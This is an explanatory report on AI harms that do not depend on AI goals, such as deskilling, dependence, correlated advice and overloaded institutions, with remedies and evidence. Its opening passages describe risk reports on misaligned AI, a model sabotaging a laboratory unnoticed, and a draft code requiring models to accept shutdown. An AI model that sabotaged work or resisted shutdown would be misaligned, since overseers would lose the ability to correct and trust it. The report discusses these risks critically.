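Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. For the first, Anthropic adds up the catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computations after safeguards. Under its definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The definition excludes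 honest mistakes.

By this definition, correct answers to homework questions add nothing to the total, no matter how many the AI gives or how much the students forget. One of the report's eight routes to disaster is an AI undermining decisions within a major government. This doesn't cover a minister who signs whatever an honest AI drafts, because the AI has undermined nothing. The narrow scope is deliberate. Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 says explicitly that it covers only threats caused largely by the model's own actions.

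METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's account of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance doesn't extend to harms that don't depend on the AI having goals, because an AI too weak to sabotage a laboratory unnoticed may still be good enough that the staff stop checking its work.

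Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers wider social effects in chapters on democracy and human flourishing, separate from its chapter on the technical problems of safety. The company plans to publish the report every year, which could make slow changes easier to see if each edition includes the same measurements.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and wants a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model that followed the code would not resist being switched off, but staff at the hospital that can no longer work without its AI would still resist a shutdown.

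## Measures aimed directly at these harms

A hospital could switch off its AI with little disruption if its staff could still do their jobs without it. Airlines and nuclear plants faced the problem of staff relying on automation long before chatbots existed, and teachers, banks and conference organisers have since tried measures of their own. There is still little evidence on how well most of these measures work.

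| Harm | Measure | Who would have to act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Practice without AI | Employers, regulators | Observational studies of pilots |
| Dependence | Assistants that give hints | Developers, teachers | Randomised trials |
| Dependence | Tested plans for changing supplier | Companies, regulators | Required in EU finance, effect on AI use unknown |
| Influence by availability | Answers that return the question | Developers | Tests on models, little on users |
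| Influence by availability | Several views at once, or tools other than chatbots | Developers, public buyers | Mostly proposals |
| Correlated advice | Different inputs for different users | Developers | Simulations with AI agents |
| Correlated advice | Several models, training for variety | Developers, large buyers | Proofs and tests on models |
| Institutional erosion | Limits, named authors, videos | Institutions | In use, no controlled comparison |
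| Institutional erosion | Fees | Institutions | Proposal |
| Institutional erosion | AI-assisted checking | Institutions | In use, with a risk of shared error |

### Practice without AI

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites rules for airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators as examples of a required minimum amount of practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, though the rule doesn't count time spent flying by hand. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Reactor operators also take a test every year and rehearse emergencies.

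Regulators mostly encourage manual flying rather than require it. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a 2013 notice from the US aviation regulator, reported a rise in handling errors and asked airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. According to Gan and Gan, government auditors found three years later that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a notice from the European regulator, is also only a recommendation. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible.

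Pilots who have recently practised flying by hand do it better. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. The study did not assign pilots to routes at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

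People also need to practise the right skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments than controlling the aircraft. None had been practising navigating without the map. A hospital should therefore have its doctors diagnose some cases without AI, because writing up notes without it would preserve a less important skill.

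Monitoring can discourage workers from practicing their skills. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 23 airlines in which respondents said pilots avoided flying by hand because they feared the flight data would show them straying from the normal limits. An employer that records every mistake might have to exempt practice sessions from recording.

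Employers may let skills fade even when they foresee the consequences. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation pays for its staff's practice and for any errors that nobody catches. A better automated checker makes human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organisation invests less in that skill. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors in normal times but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8% and 75.0%. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure would raise the first organisation's costs by about 15%. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a regulator might have to require practice.

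Training people after the AI fails may be too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes effect only in the fourth month. To have enough skill left after three months of losses, the organisation must start with

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

times as much as it needs. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) proposes that workers alternate between tasks with and without AI, but did not test this.

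### Hints instead of answers

Assistants that give hints have better evidence, since randomised trials found that they avoid much of the learning loss that ready-made answers cause. Their main drawback is that people may not like them. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and Narne (2026) randomly gave 132 programming students one of four assistants. Students were least favourable towards the one that asked guiding questions and had full information about their work, and they felt it gave them less support in completing the task. Outside a classroom, students who dislike such an assistant could open another chatbot.

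Teachers may be able to avoid this problem by designing the assistant for their own course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, most instructors made students attempt a problem before they got the answer. Exam scores rose, and students' ratings of the course did not clearly change. But the instructors also built simulations, role-plays and other tools, and the trial could not show which of these helped. It can also be hard to make the AI give only hints. One instructor rewrote its instructions several times, and it still gave too much away.

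Another option is to have the person do the task and the AI comment on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. Charging a small price for help might also encourage people to try alone first. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people asked for help less often when it cost more, although the differences in what they learned could have been due to chance.

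### Changing supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must document the plan, test it and review it periodically. A bank that rents an AI model to detect fraud, for example, should know how it would move to another supplier or do the work itself.

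How much this helps depends on how the plan is tested. Reading the plan once a year would not reveal that the bank's instructions work only with the old model. Running on the new model for a day probably would, but it requires staff time and a second contract. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) suggests building AI systems from separate parts with clearly defined inputs and outputs, which would make each part easier to replace.

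Switching suppliers protects a bank if it loses a particular product, but its staff can still lose their skills. If every supplier's model misses a new kind of fraud, the bank needs investigators who can find it. A plan for staff to take over is realistic only if they have been practising.

### Leaving the decision with the user

A developer can train an assistant to help someone think about a personal question without settling it for them. Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of getting models to do this, using questions that chatbots had previously settled. Telling seven models that the user wanted to work the matter out alone consistently reduced how often they decided for the user. Retraining four of the models worked about as well.

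When the models had to guess the user's goal, the three commercial ones assumed the user wanted a fast answer about half the time, while the four smaller models did so at most 8% of the time. A developer could therefore change its model's answers considerably just by changing what the model assumes. But the models that changed most got the lowest scores from a program that rates the quality of answers, and people preferred the original answers in the moment. The researchers did not test whether the new answers led anyone to decide more for themselves.

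Their analysis of an earlier three-week experiment suggests that an assistant's behaviour can affect how often people ask it to settle personal questions. The experiment randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. People made such requests in 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, but it suggests that making a chatbot challenge its users would not reduce these requests.

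*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes showing several characters side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact checker, so that users have to compare the characters' views. This could backfire. The paper cites an experiment in which several AI agents with different positions shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. Characters that all run on one model may also share its mistakes. Another design in the paper, in which users commit to a position before they see the AI's counterarguments, might be safer.

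Some tasks don't need a conversation. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* suggests sliders, simulations and search forms, which let people change the inputs and see how the results change. The employee choosing a pension could see all four plans in a table and adjust her retirement age, so she wouldn't miss a plan because a chatbot hadn't mentioned it. The film experiment gives this idea some support, since the order of a complete list had almost no effect on what people chose. However, somebody has to build a separate tool for each kind of decision, and according to the paper, conversation suits some people better, including some with disabilities. Governments could encourage such tools by buying them for schools and hospitals.

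### Different inputs for different users

Identical advice can overload a resource even if the advice is correct. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested a way to prevent this. Nine AI agents each had one job left and one last chance to send it to one of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

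min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

At most eight jobs could get done. The agents had just learned that A was working again after a failure, and with most models, nearly all of them chose it, so only six jobs got done. An agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, but one that stayed with A had only a six in nine chance.

The researchers then added a number to each agent's message without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one.

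| Model | Jobs done, no number | Jobs done, same number | Jobs done, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The different numbers helped Sol and Gemini even though almost the same share of agents chose A as with a common number. Whole groups tended to move together when they had a common number, so sometimes nearly every agent crowded onto B, while different numbers split each group up. Luna and Haiku barely reacted to the numbers.

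Explicit rules can work better, but rules that cover only some agents can make results worse. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with low numbers to use B and the others to use A, Sol and Haiku completed 7.46 jobs on average. When they instructed only the agents with low numbers, Haiku improved but Luna got worse, because too many of its other agents also chose B.

Varying advice in this way would suit a navigation app better than a medical one, and the drivers it diverted might benefit too. But the experiment used only AI agents, and people might ignore a recommendation if they knew it was partly random.

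### Why a second supplier helps less than expected

Buying advice from several suppliers seems an obvious way to avoid shared errors. Suppose two models are each wrong with probability q, and the correlation between their errors is r. Both are wrong with probability

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

If two models each fail 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both fail together 5.5% of the time. Adding the second supplier then prevents only 45% of failures, rather than the 90% a buyer might expect.

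*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when adding more models can help if they all learn from the same data. Suppose one in a thousand job applicants has an unusual but suitable background. If the training data cover 1,000 randomly chosen people, there is a 37% chance that none of them has this background. Every employer's model may then reject such applicants, however many models there are. With data on 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that in cases like this only more data can solve the problem.

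When a model makes a mistake because of random choices during training, and not because the data are poor, training another model on the same data with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability that all the models are wrong about the same person falls exponentially as the number of models grows. A company that screens applicants for 20 employers could therefore train 20 models instead of selling them all the same one, though training and checking them would cost more. The proofs concern yes-or-no decisions, so they may not apply to a chatbot's advice on a quarrel.

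Developers can also train a single model to give more varied answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values. For example, some people who have lost a relative want a religious answer, while others want a secular one. The English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of people's preferences.

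During training, people can't show that they prefer a religious answer if none of the options is religious. Ordinary sampling produced at least one answer with traditional values in only 15% of sets of four. When the researchers asked a model for four answers with diverse values, the share rose to 60%. Answers from one model prompted this way taught models a range of preferences much better than ordinary answers from 21 models. The researchers used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons, which other developers can use.

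This is good evidence that developers can make answers more varied without more suppliers. But answers that reflect different values can still contain the same errors. For example, a model could give religious and secular users different condolences and still tell both the wrong voting deadline. An assistant that learns to match each user's values might also flatter users more.

### Protecting an institution's time

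STOC, the theoretical computer science conference that received 1,665 papers for 2027, now limits each author to five submissions. It publishes the submissions with the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The limit stops one person from sending in dozens of papers, but it doesn't stop hundreds of newcomers from sending one each. Listing names publicly gives people a reason to hold back weak work, though reviewers who see a famous name may be more lenient. The video is the most direct check on whether an author understands the paper, unless the author is reading an AI-written script. Reviewers would also need about 830 hours in total to watch the videos, if each lasted ten minutes and three reviewers watched it.

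It is hard to tell whether the rules work, because submissions might have risen even more without them. Another conference could find out by requiring videos from a random half of authors and comparing how long reviewers take and how many mistakes they find.

Institutions can also require people who submit work to help check it. ICLR began requiring this for its 2025 edition. According to Gan and Gan, submissions rose by about 60% that year, but the number of reviewers more than doubled, which reduced the load on each reviewer. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 32%, so each had 14.1 papers on average instead of 11.6. Authors who have to review may also be more tempted to let a chatbot do it.

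Fees would discourage careless submissions, but they would also deter people who can't afford them. A conference could return the fee for any paper that reviewers considered a serious attempt. A planning office has less justification for charging, because residents have a right to be heard whether or not they can pay. It could instead let residents add their names to an existing objection, which would show how many people agree without giving staff six hundred letters to read.

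AI can speed up checking, but it works least well when it resembles the AI that did the work. In the example of the two suppliers, each model misses 10% of mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer's AI will miss 55% of the mistakes that the author's AI left in the paper. A different kind of check, such as software that verifies formal proofs by fixed rules, therefore helps more than another similar model.

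### When one remedy makes another harm worse

Better AI checking would shorten an institution's queue, but by Gan and Gan's argument it would also give the institution less reason to keep its staff skilled. In their model, staff can respond to a checker failure by treating more work as suspicious. If they wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. But someone then has to recheck four times as many sound submissions while the institution has no working checker.

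Practice without AI can also create a backlog. Suppose an office answers 20 letters a day with AI and 12 without, and receives 95 letters a week. With AI every day, it can answer 100 a week. If it works without AI one day a week, it can answer only 92, and the backlog grows by three letters a week. If it works without AI one day a month, it can answer only eight fewer letters that month and still keep up. The office would have to test whether one day a month is enough to maintain the staff's skills.
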